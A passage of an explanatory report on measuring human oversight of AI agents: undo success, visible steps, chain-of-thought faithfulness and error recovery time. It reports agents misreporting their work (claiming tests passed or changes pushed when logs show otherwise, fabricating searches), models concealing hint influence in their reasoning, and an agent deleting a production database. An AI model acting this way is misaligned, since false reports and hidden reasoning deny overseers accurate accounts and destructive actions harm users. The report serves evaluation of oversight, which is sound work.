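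#### Outside effects

Research on undo is scarce, especially on reversing effects outside the system, such as payments. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found that 27 (6%) offered any way to roll back. That count combines correcting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow and reversing an outside effect. Ding and colleagues consider the last of these the rarest, so almost certainly fewer than 27 works offer it. Most of what they counted was research, so the 6% doesn't show how many products have an undo button.

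### Calculating a restore rate

Suppose a tester runs 50 undo tests on the office assistant and 45 of them restore everything. The restore rate is 45 / 50, or 90%, but all five failures involve outside effects:

| What the action changed | Tests | Restored everything | Restore rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 30 | 30 | 100% | 89–100% |
| Conversation state | 12 | 12 | 100% | 76–100% |
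| Outside effects | 8 | 3 | 38% | 14–69% |
| All | 50 | 45 | 90% | 79–96% |

The eight outside effects were five payments and three emails. The assistant cancelled the three payments scheduled for the next day, but the other two had already gone through and customers had received all three emails.

The overall rate depends heavily on which tests the tester chose. Another 70 successful file tests would raise it to 115 / 120, or 96%, with no change to the product. Weighting the results by the actions that matter in ordinary use is more informative. Suppose, as before, that the 60 consequential actions in the invented log were 14 payments, 34 messages to outsiders and 12 deletions. If undo worked as often as it did in the tests, it would reverse all 12 deletions, about 8 of the payments and none of the messages, which is about 20 of the 60, or a third.

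This estimate is rough because it relies on five payments and three emails. It also assumes that users schedule payments for the next day as often as the tester did. If the firm pays every invoice immediately, undo may not reverse any of them. Testers should try several delays between the action and pressing undo, and record each one.

Two of the five failures might still allow compensation. If a supplier returns a mistaken payment but the bank keeps a €15 fee, the report should record a failed undo, a successful compensation and a cost of €15. The time the compensation takes counts towards recovery time.

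A developer could raise the restore rate by removing the undo command where it works badly. If the developer removed it for messages and payments, only the other 42 tests would remain, and the rate would be 42 / 42, or 100%, but users could no longer cancel a scheduled payment. A report should therefore publish the audit sheet beside the restore rate and show which kinds of action have no undo.

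## Measuring whether users can see and follow the intermediate steps

Stop and undo controls help only users who notice that something has gone wrong. In the office session, the employee took twenty minutes to notice that the price list had been deleted. A list of steps on her screen could have alerted her sooner, but only if it included the deletion, described it correctly and was clear enough for her to follow.

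### Plans, actions, sources and reasoning

"Visible steps" can mean four different things, and a product may show some of them and not others.

| What the screen shows | Office example | What a tester compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Replace the old price list" | The actions that followed |
| Actions taken | "Deleted the old price list" | The event log and the files |
| Sources used | The email that brought the new list | What the assistant opened, and what it contains |
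| Written reasoning | "The new list covers everything in the old one" | No direct record exists |

An agent's plan is a poor guide to what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, logs and final reports in an early release of the SWE-chat coding sessions. In the 2,646 sessions with both a recognisable plan and a log, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Straying from the plan was not necessarily a fault, since programmers were no more likely to change the agent's code afterwards. However, the further an agent strayed, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. The comparison is coarse, because it sorts all steps into six types and the typical report made only four claims.

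Even an accurate list of sources can do little to help users. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft Research, to compare ticket prices for an aquarium. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't on the official website, but decided "I'm just gonna trust it".

### Step coverage

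step coverage = actions the user can see in the interface / actions in the log

The tester has to decide whether an action counts as visible if the user must open a panel to see it. Reporting results under both definitions avoids a dispute over which one is right.

Suppose the office assistant's step list shows 1,900 of the 2,000 actions in the invented log. Coverage is 95%, but the 100 missing actions could include all 12 deletions, for instance if a second agent made them and the list omits its work. Step coverage, like confirmation coverage, therefore needs a separate figure for each kind of action.

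Coverage also depends on which display people read. Many users leave an agent to work and read only its final report. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's 5,115 usable sessions, final reports referred to an average of 9.4% of the logged actions. That figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. Each claim could match at most one action, so a typical report, with four claims for a session of 59 actions, could cover at most about 7%. The share of consequential actions that a report mentions would be a more useful measure. The sessions contained 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as forced overwrites and bulk deletions, but in the 9.4% average each counts the same as opening a file.

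### Step fidelity

step fidelity = displayed steps that match what the agent executed / displayed steps checked

To measure fidelity, a tester draws a random sample of displayed steps and compares each with the log and with the files or accounts it affected. A step should count as a match only if it names the operation and the file, because a vague description such as "Tidied the price lists" would match almost anything. If 188 of 200 steps match, fidelity is 94%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 90% to 97%.

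Fidelity should be high when software copies the steps directly from the log, and is less certain when the model describes its own work. For *From Watching to Steering* (2026), Yan, Lei and colleagues (not the Yan who wrote the permission study) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who questioned the reliability of agents' summaries. Their doubts seem justified. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a report in which an agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files but never running a test. In another report, the agent claimed to have pushed its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no such command. One participant using Magentic-UI believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart when there were two.

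Claims about results need a stricter check than claims about actions. To check the claim "All tests pass", the tester should look for the command that ran the tests and read its output.

The rate of unsupported claims by agents is harder to establish. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge the claims that simple matching rules could not settle, which gave an overall rate of 35.3%. But the model and a human coder agreed on only 56% of a sample of 99 claims, and the model accepted far more claims than the human did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the 35.3% figure, which is not reliable enough to quote as an error rate.

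### Opening the display and understanding it

Logs can record the share of sessions in which users open the step list when it is available, but opening the list doesn't show that they read it. If hardly anyone opens it, high coverage and fidelity are of little use.

Yan and colleagues measured attention by cursor position. Six of eight expert users spent most of their time in the panel that displayed the agent's steps, which the researchers took as a sign that the display was effective. But users can read one panel while their cursor is in another. Eye-tracking would record where people look, but people can watch closely and still be confused. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), seven participants lost track of whether the agent was running, stopped or waiting for them, although participants had been very attentive. Another participant mistook text from the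 web page's code for the agent's reasoning, and then gave a wrong account of what the agent had done.

A better test asks users to find a seeded error. Suppose 20 employees each review a recording of the office assistant at work. Each recording contains 100 actions, of which the step list shows 95, so coverage is 95%. The tester has made one of the displayed steps wrong, such as a payment to a supplier's old account. Eight employees find it, which is 8 / 20, or 40% (95% interval 22% to 61%). The tester then looks at what the other 12 did:

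| What happened | Employees |
|---|---|
| Never opened the step list | 5 |
| Opened the list but did not reach the wrong step | 4 |
| Read the wrong step and thought it was right | 3 |

Raising coverage to 100% would not help any of them, because the list already included the wrong step. The first five need a reason to open the list, the next four need it to be shorter or better organised, and the last three need more information in the step itself, such as the account number on file.

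Users should have to point to the wrong step and say what is wrong with it, since they could guess that there is an error. As in tests of approval prompts, some recordings should contain no error.

Another test is to stop the recording and ask participants what the agent will do next. With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, but people can often work out the answer from the task alone, so a comparison group should see only the request. If 14 of 20 people predict correctly with the step list and 12 of 20 without it, the list has added little.

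### Two displays with different results

Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's work as a branching diagram. They compared it with the plain text log of OpenCode, the agent it runs on. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real sessions, five with each display. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. People answered 95% of the questions correctly with the diagram and 76% with the log. They took an average of 44 seconds per question with the diagram and 100 with the log.

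Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had less success with their new display for Magentic-UI, which added a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and highlights linking both to screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight of the agent's answers, half of them wrong, using the original display for four and the new one for the rest.

| | Original display | New display |
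|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when users correctly rejected an answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when users accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display made people faster at rejecting wrong answers, but they made only two more correct judgements out of 48. Their confidence rose most when they had accepted a wrong answer. These results are tentative because the study had 12 participants, and the 95% interval for the confidence result only just excludes zero.

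The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. The answers to VibeTrace's questions were in the excerpt, and the diagram marked failed steps in red. Magentic-UI's users had to decide whether an answer was true, which could depend on a web page that the agent had misread or never opened. The new display could also have low step fidelity because it could repeat the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick beside it, which made the false claim very persuasive.

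An earlier experiment by the same team had similar results. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked "reasonable". Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the process and 65% with a checklist of requirements, although the tasks differed between displays. A sensible process can still contain a wrong price, so a comprehension test should include errors in the details as well as in the overall approach.

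### Why written reasoning needs its own test

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reports what actually influenced the answer. If the assistant writes that it chose a supplier for its fast delivery, an evaluator can confirm from the log that the assistant read the delivery times, but not that they influenced its choice.

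Since no record of the real influences exists, researchers add one of their own. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Count the hint as an influence only if the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

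acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

If a hint changes 80 of 500 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 20 of those 80, the acknowledgment rate is 20 / 80, or 25%. The other 420 answers do not count, because the hint did not change them.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). As Young reports them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a long explanation is not evidence of faithfulness.

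Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. The choice of judge also affects the rate. In Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three ways of classifying the same 10,276 influenced answers gave overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. An acknowledgement rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the wording of the hints and the judge's instructions.

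### Newer models

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, ran the test in October on 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 60 questions that it could usually answer correctly without a hint. All 11 models followed simple hints, often without acknowledging them. They measured this as the share of questions on which a model silently followed the hint, minus the share on which it chose the same wrong option without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open-weight models to 38 for GPT-5.5.

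They also tried hints that the model had to decode, for example by converting letters to numbers and adding them. With these hints, the rate at which most models followed a hint without saying so fell close to the level expected with no hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed these hints often, but almost always showed the calculation. The proposed explanation is that a model has to write down a calculation that is too hard to do in one pass. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that models may instead be less likely to follow a hint once they have to reason about it openly.

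Their study also measures how often a model follows hints separately from how often it conceals having followed them. A report should include both numbers, because a model that conceals 8 of the 10 hints it follows has a concealment rate of 80% but misleads fewer readers than one that conceals 10 of 40, a rate of 25%.

For an office assistant, where a hint appears may matter more than how hard it is to decode. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in text returned by a tool, such as a batch of emails. When an answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to state in its reasoning that it was tailoring the answer if the sign came from a tool than if it came from the user.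 The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model also disclosed the tailoring less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tool text and user messages.

An assistant that reads mail gets much of its information this way. If it favours a supplier because of a remark in an old email, it can do so without a difficult calculation, so it doesn't have to write the reason down. The result for complex hints is therefore not very reassuring here.

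### Summaries in place of reasoning

Users of many products never see the model's full reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation, the thinking text that Claude returns is a summary, and many models omit it by default. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that o3 and o4-mini also show only summaries of their reasoning. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models are an exception, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can return the models' raw reasoning.

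Summarising a model's reasoning can also remove an acknowledgement of the hint. Young's keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Final answers are not the same as summaries of reasoning, and a keyword search is crude, but the gap is large enough that testers should run the hint test on the text users actually see. If Dhoot and colleagues used the ordinary public interfaces for the commercial models, they were judging summaries for at least some of them, and the summarising may have caused part of the apparent concealment in the October results.

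### An experiment with reasoning written for users

Even faithful reasoning is useful only if people can find the mistakes in it. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (August 2026) tested a format designed to make mistakes easier to find. The model divides its solution into self-contained steps, each with a goal, its premises and a partial result. Users can click a step to highlight the earlier steps it depends on, or correct it and have the model redo everything that follows.

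Eighty online participants checked solutions to four school-level maths problems, two of which the model had got wrong. One group saw the new format and the other saw standard reasoning. Anyone who judged a solution wrong wrote a correction, and the model tried again.

| | New format | Standard reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37 | 43 |
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
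| Trust, out of 7 | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Participants who recognised at least one mistake | 13 | 24 |
| Successful corrections, among those participants | 36% | 60% |

Participants found the new format easier to use and more useful, and both differences were statistically significant in one-sided tests. The differences in trust, judgement and correction were not significant. The model solved 95.9% of a standard set of 1,319 problems with the new format and 95.3% without it, so the format did not make it less accurate.

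Error detection did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither group did much better than the 50% they would have scored by accepting every solution without checking. Only 35% of the first group ever recognised a mistake, compared with 56% of the second. A simple test of that gap gives a p-value of about 0.06, so it could be due to chance, but it is certainly not evidence that the new format helps. The correction rates exclude everyone who never spotted a mistake, which makes both formats look better than they were.

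Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits, because the new solutions were about three times as long. The experiment is also limited because little was at stake for the participants, and Schröppel excluded 42 of the 122 people recruited for failing attention checks or repeatedly copying text. Still, anyone who had measured only satisfaction would have considered the format a success. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites a related finding that highlighting parts of the reasoning can help people recognise correct answers but can also make wrong ones more persuasive.

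### Long lists and parallel steps

Reasoning can be longer than users want to read. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), the reasoning for a single maths question ran to 97 steps, and one participant filtered the list to show only the plans, results and answers. Participants in *ReTrace* (2025) found plain reasoning text demanding to check, and one said that a diagram let them see how the steps connected. Shortening the list can also cause problems, since Magentic-UI's summaries could hide errors that were already hard to find in its full list. A tester can look for the best level of detail by showing the same seeded error to different people at different levels, then recording the catch rate and the time taken.

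Parallel work makes the steps harder to follow and the measures harder to calculate. In one of Yan and colleagues' cases, an agent sent two helpers to research different designs at the same time. One helper ran into three errors. The first, a limit on web searches, had no lasting effect, but the other two prevented the agent from producing the web page the user had asked for. A single list ordered by time would mix the two helpers' steps, and a reader could easily connect an error with the wrong task.

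The log therefore needs two more fields, one for the helper that took each action and one for the step that started it. Coverage should be measured separately for each helper, because a display that shows everything the main agent does may show none of its helpers' work. Prediction questions also need to name a helper, since "What happens next?" has several correct answers when three helpers are working at once.

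## Measuring the time needed to recover from an error

Recovery time runs from the first wrong action until the state is correct again. In that time, someone has to find the wrong step (in the main agent's list or a helper's), stop the harm, find the cause, give a correction and check the result. The total time does not show which of these was slow.

### The timeline of one error

Suppose the office assistant deletes the old price list at 10:00 and starts quoting full prices to the two customers who have discounts. At 10:20 the employee notices that the discounts are gone and presses stop, and the last queued quotation goes out at 10:21. By 10:26 she has found the cause, an email telling everyone to discard old price lists. At 10:28 she asks the assistant to search older emails for the discounts. By 10:40 both discounts are in a new file, and at 10:44 a colleague confirms that they are right.

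| Interval | Formula | Log event that ends it | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | noticed − started | First stop, undo, complaint or automatic alert about the error | 20 min |
| Containment | harm stopped − noticed | Last harmful action | 1 min |
| Diagnosis | cause found − harm stopped | A marker added by the user or tester | 5 min |
| Correction | correction given − cause found | Instruction, undo command or manual edit | 2 min |
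| Repair | restored − correction given | First state that passes a check of the files or accounts | 12 min |
| Verification | verified − restored | End of the user's own check | 4 min |

Recovery time is restored − started, or 40 minutes, and the employee could be sure of the result after 44.

Software rarely records when a user finds the cause of an error. In a laboratory, participants can mark that moment by thinking aloud or pressing a key. With ordinary logs, it is safer to measure diagnosis and correction as one interval. Some users press undo without ever learning the cause. Their diagnosis time should be left blank, because a zero would lower the average.

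Harm can also be complete before anyone notices it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds. A faster stop button would not have helped. Because the containment formula would give a negative number here, the tester should record that there was nothing left to stop.

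That case is one of 695 publicly reported incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues classified. In 152, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it in time. Attempts to stop the system or hand control to a person failed in 42 incidents, and the same number had no effective repair. An incident can belong to several groups. Because the counts depend on what people report, they don't show how often recovery fails at each stage.

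### User time, waiting time and who did the repair

The employee did not know about the error for the first 20 of the 40 minutes. She then spent 8 minutes stopping the assistant, finding the cause and writing the correction. During the 12-minute repair, she answered the assistant's questions for 3 minutes and waited for 9. Including the final check, she spent 15 minutes working and 9 waiting because of the error. A developer needs both figures because a faster model would shorten the waiting, while a clearer list of steps would shorten the work.

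Users may still be working on the task when they stop typing. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues spent 62% of the task without typing when they fixed a silent defect, and 43% when they missed it. They were probably reading or thinking during that time. Time should count as waiting only when the agent is working and the user has nothing to do. The tester may have to ask users what they were doing during long gaps.

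The log should also record who introduced the error, who noticed it and who repaired it, since these may be different participants. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) records all three for a person working with a team of agents. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors in three experiments, but carried out only one repair. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made scientific sense, so averaging their detection times would mix two kinds of checking.

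People sometimes intervene when no error has occurred. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), some takeovers were to help agents with awkward menus and captchas, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. A takeover should start a recovery record only if something had gone wrong.

### Producing comparable errors

Errors in ordinary work vary so much that a product may seem to recover faster just because its errors were easier. A tester can avoid this by restoring the same saved files and conversation before each session, then introducing the same error at the same step. Errors of different severity need separate results:

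| Severity | Seeded error | What counts as restored |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A reminder has the wrong date | The reminder has the right date |
| Moderate | The assistant deletes the price list | Both discounts are on file and no other file has changed |
| Serious | The assistant pays €1,840 to the wrong dummy account | The money is back and the right supplier has received it once |

The last column has to be set before the test, or testers may accept whatever state the user reached. If the user can only compensate for the error and not undo it, the timing can end when the compensation is complete.

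The way the system reports an error also has to stay the same. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) compares error messages returned by a tool with notes placed in the user's part of the conversation after the failed call is removed. With no further guidance, the small model Qwen2.5-7B correctly repeated a call after a temporary fault in 37% of conversations with the tool message and 100% with the note. But when the right response was to stop, its success rate fell from 100% with the tool message to 30% with the note.

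Recovery also becomes less common further from the original mistake. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six agents took over failed tasks at different distances from the mistake, called depths, without hints. They recovered 48 of 619 states (8%) at depth 0, 16 of 401 (4%) at depth 10 and none of 180 at depth 25. The weaker agents supplied most of these cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 together recovered 22 of 78 (28%) at depth 0 and 8 of 37 (22%) at depth 10, but none of 9 at depth 25. Fewer tasks lasted long enough to be tested at the greater depths, and those tasks may have been harder, so delay may not explain the whole decline.

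Testers should also check that a repair lasts until the end of the session. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, separately counts runs in which the assistant corrected an error and later undid the correction. Its stricter definitions of recovery include one based on the user's consent. Testers should also check how the assistant made the repair, because an assistant that retrieves a mistaken payment by moving money without permission restores the balance but creates another problem.

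### Counting repair turns in conversation

When a chatbot misunderstands a question, the user repairs the conversation by rephrasing, and there may be no file to restore. The number of attempts is often more informative than the time taken, which depends on typing speed.

Conversation researchers divide a repair into the source of the trouble, the signal that something is wrong, and the solution. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) uses this division to examine language models. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) distinguishes three ways users respond to a misunderstanding: rephrasing the request, correcting the misunderstanding directly, or restarting the conversation. All three count as repair turns here.

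Suppose the employee asks for the total of May's invoices, meaning those the firm received, and the assistant adds up those the firm sent. She explains that she meant incoming invoices, but the next total includes one from April. She asks for May only, and the third answer is right. Her two corrections count as two repair turns. A request to split the total by supplier would not count as a repair turn, because it asks for something new.

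Restarts can make a system look better than it is. If the employee opens a new conversation after the first wrong answer and gets the right total, a log that treats the conversations separately will contain one short conversation with no repairs and another with no errors. The analyst should link both to the same task and count the restart as one repair turn. If she gives up after two repair turns, the number of turns needed is unknown but greater than two.

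The delay before the first repair turn should be counted separately. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes the user's first reply after a misunderstanding becomes visible as the last chance to correct it easily, before later messages build on the mistake. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites research by Laban and colleagues in which models relied on early misreadings of vague requests and then struggled to recover. If the employee had asked for a chart and a letter to the accountant before noticing the wrong total, one repair turn might fix the total but leave both documents wrong.

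### Errors that nobody has repaired yet

Suppose a tester follows ten errors for 60 minutes. Users recover from six of them, after 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 20 minutes, and the other four are still unrecovered at the end. Those four are censored observations, because the tester knows only that their recovery times exceed 60 minutes. Three ways of summarising these results give very different answers:

- The mean of the six recovered errors is 42 / 6, or 7 minutes.
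- The mean with the other four counted as 60 minutes is (42 + 240) / 10, or 28.2 minutes.
- The median over all ten, calculated by the Kaplan-Meier method, is 8 minutes.

The first figure leaves out users who never recovered, so it can improve when the product gets worse. If the user who needed 20 minutes had never recovered, the mean would fall from 7 minutes to 4.4. The second figure depends on when the tester stopped watching. With a two-hour limit and no further recoveries, it would be 52.2 minutes. The one-hour figure is still useful if the report describes it as the average time an error lasted within the first hour.

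The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the share of errors still unrecovered after each recovery:

new share = previous share × (1 − recoveries at this time / errors still under observation just before it)

| Minutes | Under observation just before | Recovered | Share still unrecovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 50% |
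| 20 | 5 | 1 | 40% |

The median is 8 minutes, the first time at which the share reaches 50% or less. Some statistics programs give 14 minutes instead, the midpoint between 8 and 20, because the share stays at exactly 50% between those times.

Because everyone was observed for the same 60 minutes, ranking the ten times would give the same median. The method is needed when some sessions end early. If one of the four unrecovered errors had been in a session that ended after 6 minutes, only five errors would have been under observation at 8 minutes. The share of errors still unrecovered would then fall from 60% to 60% × 4/5, or 48%. The calculation uses the 6 minutes the short session lasted and assumes only that its error was no harder to recover from than the others.

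That assumption fails when people leave because they are stuck. In the 16 sessions of *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), for example, participants worked under time limits and could abandon a task. If a user gives up after 10 minutes, the error should stay in the calculation as unrecovered until the planned limit, unless someone else repairs it. Removing it at 10 minutes would treat the user as if they had left for an unrelated reason, such as a meeting.

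The main result should be the share of errors that users recovered from within a stated time, together with the median recovery time over all errors, including unrecovered ones. Here, users recovered from 6 of 10 errors within 60 minutes, and the median was 8 minutes. If they had recovered from fewer than half, the report should give the median as "more than 60 minutes". Ten errors are too few for a precise estimate, and a 95% interval for this median runs from about 3 minutes to more than 60.

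### What user studies have timed

Published studies handle unfinished repairs in different ways. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), 103 people had three attempts to repair short pieces of code after reading either a standard error message or one of two versions rewritten by a language model. The study measured repair time only for those who succeeded, but it also measured the success rate and number of attempts. Readers need these figures to interpret the repair time, because a message that helped slower programmers succeed could raise the average.

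*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) separates solved tasks from unsolved ones. Programmers with a language model seemed somewhat faster on the easier tasks they solved. On unsolved tasks, people spent far too long going in a useless direction, which an average of the solved tasks alone would have left out.

Other experiments time only the diagnosis. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered questions about agents' past runs, including some about debugging. They took 90 seconds on average with a new display and 145 with an existing one. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared displays for Magentic-UI, they used a timer that turned red after five minutes, which may have led participants to end the longest searches early.

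Recovery time also has to be interpreted together with the number of errors. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents with 48 participants. Strategies based on reviewing a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions, but people's ability to correct the ones they could see did not improve as much. A product could therefore prevent many errors while its users remain slow to recover from the rest.

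Participants in all of these experiments are told to work on a problem or judge a result. The experiments don't measure the time before anyone starts looking, which was half of the recovery time in the office.

### How often agents recover by themselves

Some errors need no attention from the user. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop software. For each error, they recorded when it began, when the agent first visibly recognised it, if it did, and which observable state would count as recovery. Language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. Repeated failed attempts counted as part of the same error, but an error that returned after a confirmed recovery counted as a new one.

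The agents recovered from 725 errors (52%) without outside help. The rate was 54.8% in the desktop and browser tasks of one dataset and 32.8% in the web tasks of another. The median recovery took two steps in the first dataset and three in the second, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively.

Those medians leave out the 678 errors from which the agents never recovered. In the first dataset, the median over all errors would be near the 91st percentile of the successful recovery times, if the unrecovered errors were observed for long enough. In the second, the agents might never recover from half of the errors, so there might be no median. Two steps is typical of a successful recovery, but a user deciding whether to wait for the agent also needs to know that agents failed to recover from nearly half of the errors in that dataset.

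In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent gave no visible sign of recognising the error, so measuring recovery time from the moment of recognition would leave out nearly a quarter of them. Partial recovery was of little use. The agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. These percentages are dated because the models, which include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, are well behind current ones.

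### Searching for errors that nobody noticed

An ordinary log does not mark an error that nobody notices as an error, so the error cannot be included in the data even as a censored observation. Detecting an error can take much longer than the rest of the recovery. In 16 of the 30 coding-agent incidents that Yan reconstructed from bug reports, users noticed the problem only after the damage was done.

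*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and detection took 10 to 100 times as long as repair. In one case, error messages got into the source material for a daily summary, and the model turned them into a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The system had 4,286 automated tests, but a person reading its output caught about 70% of the failures.

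Wu studied a single system, which he owns and operates, and included only failures that someone had found and fully investigated. This leaves out failures that were still hidden, so the true range of detection times may be longer. The selection also partly explains why people discovered such a high share of the failures, because problems that the tests caught at once never became silent failures.

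An auditor can search for hidden errors by drawing a random sample of finished tasks and comparing the files, messages and payments with what the user wanted. Suppose the ten errors above came from the 100 tasks in the invented log. An auditor checks 20 of those tasks at random and finds an unnoticed error in two of them, both more than an hour old. That suggests about 10 unnoticed errors in the 100 tasks, although the 95% interval runs from roughly 3 to 30. Adding 10 errors would lower the share recovered within an hour from 6 of 10 to 6 of 20 and raise the median recovery time from 8 minutes to more than 60.

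When an audit finds an error, recovery time is measured from the mistaken action. Observation ends when the auditor finds the error, because a repair prompted by the audit cannot be used to measure how long the user would have taken. Adding seeded errors is useful because the tester knows exactly when they began.

### Where errors enter long tasks

Agents often have the information they need to detect an error long before a task fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The study looked for the earliest mistake that led to the final failure, then for any evidence against it and any attempt to correct it.

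The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In the larger of the two collections, which supplied 88 of the runs, the failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later, after another 67% of the run. Wrong decisions made with adequate information started 42% of the failures. Another 26% began with fabrication, such as an agent reporting the result of a search it had never made.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those runs. In 41 they received it but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. Agents responded in 34, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the underlying false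 belief.

This seems to conflict with the 52% recovery rate that Duan and colleagues found, but the samples differ. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied only failed runs, and for each they chose an error that had led to the failure. If an agent had fully corrected such an error, the run might have succeeded and been excluded from the sample. Their result shows how recovery fails and cannot be used as a recovery rate.

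They also judged which controls could have both detected the error and reached the part of the system it affected. More than one control could apply to a run:

| Control | Runs it could have reached, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 (74%) |
| Task requirements and limits fixed at the start | 64 (67%) |
| Checking beliefs against the real files or websites | 41 (43%) |
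| Rules for ending a run that has stalled | 38 (40%) |
| Recording the source of each stored fact | 36 (38%) |
| Review by a person | 31 (33%) |
| Saved checkpoints | 1 (1%) |

Checkpoints score so low because a saved copy cannot detect errors. In 35 runs, restoring the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough once someone had found the error. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it. A developer who sees long recovery times should therefore find out whether detection or repair is slow before adding a better undo command.

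These percentages are estimates. Claude labelled the runs, and no people labelled a sample for comparison. In 59% of the 88 runs that already had human labels, the starting point Claude chose was within one step of the one people had marked as decisive, although the two labels answer slightly different questions. The tasks were questions and programming problems in isolated test environments with no users present, so the 33% for human review is not based on observing people review anything. Wang, Wen and colleagues did not rerun the tasks with any of the controls in place.

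## Working out how often a system should ask

In the invented log, the office assistant asked for confirmation before 400 of its 2,000 actions, a confirmation share of 20%. We can't tell whether that is too high or too low without working out how often it should ask. If it never asked, the employee would learn of a wrong payment only after the money had gone, but if it asked before every action, she would answer 20 prompts per task, nearly all about harmless actions.

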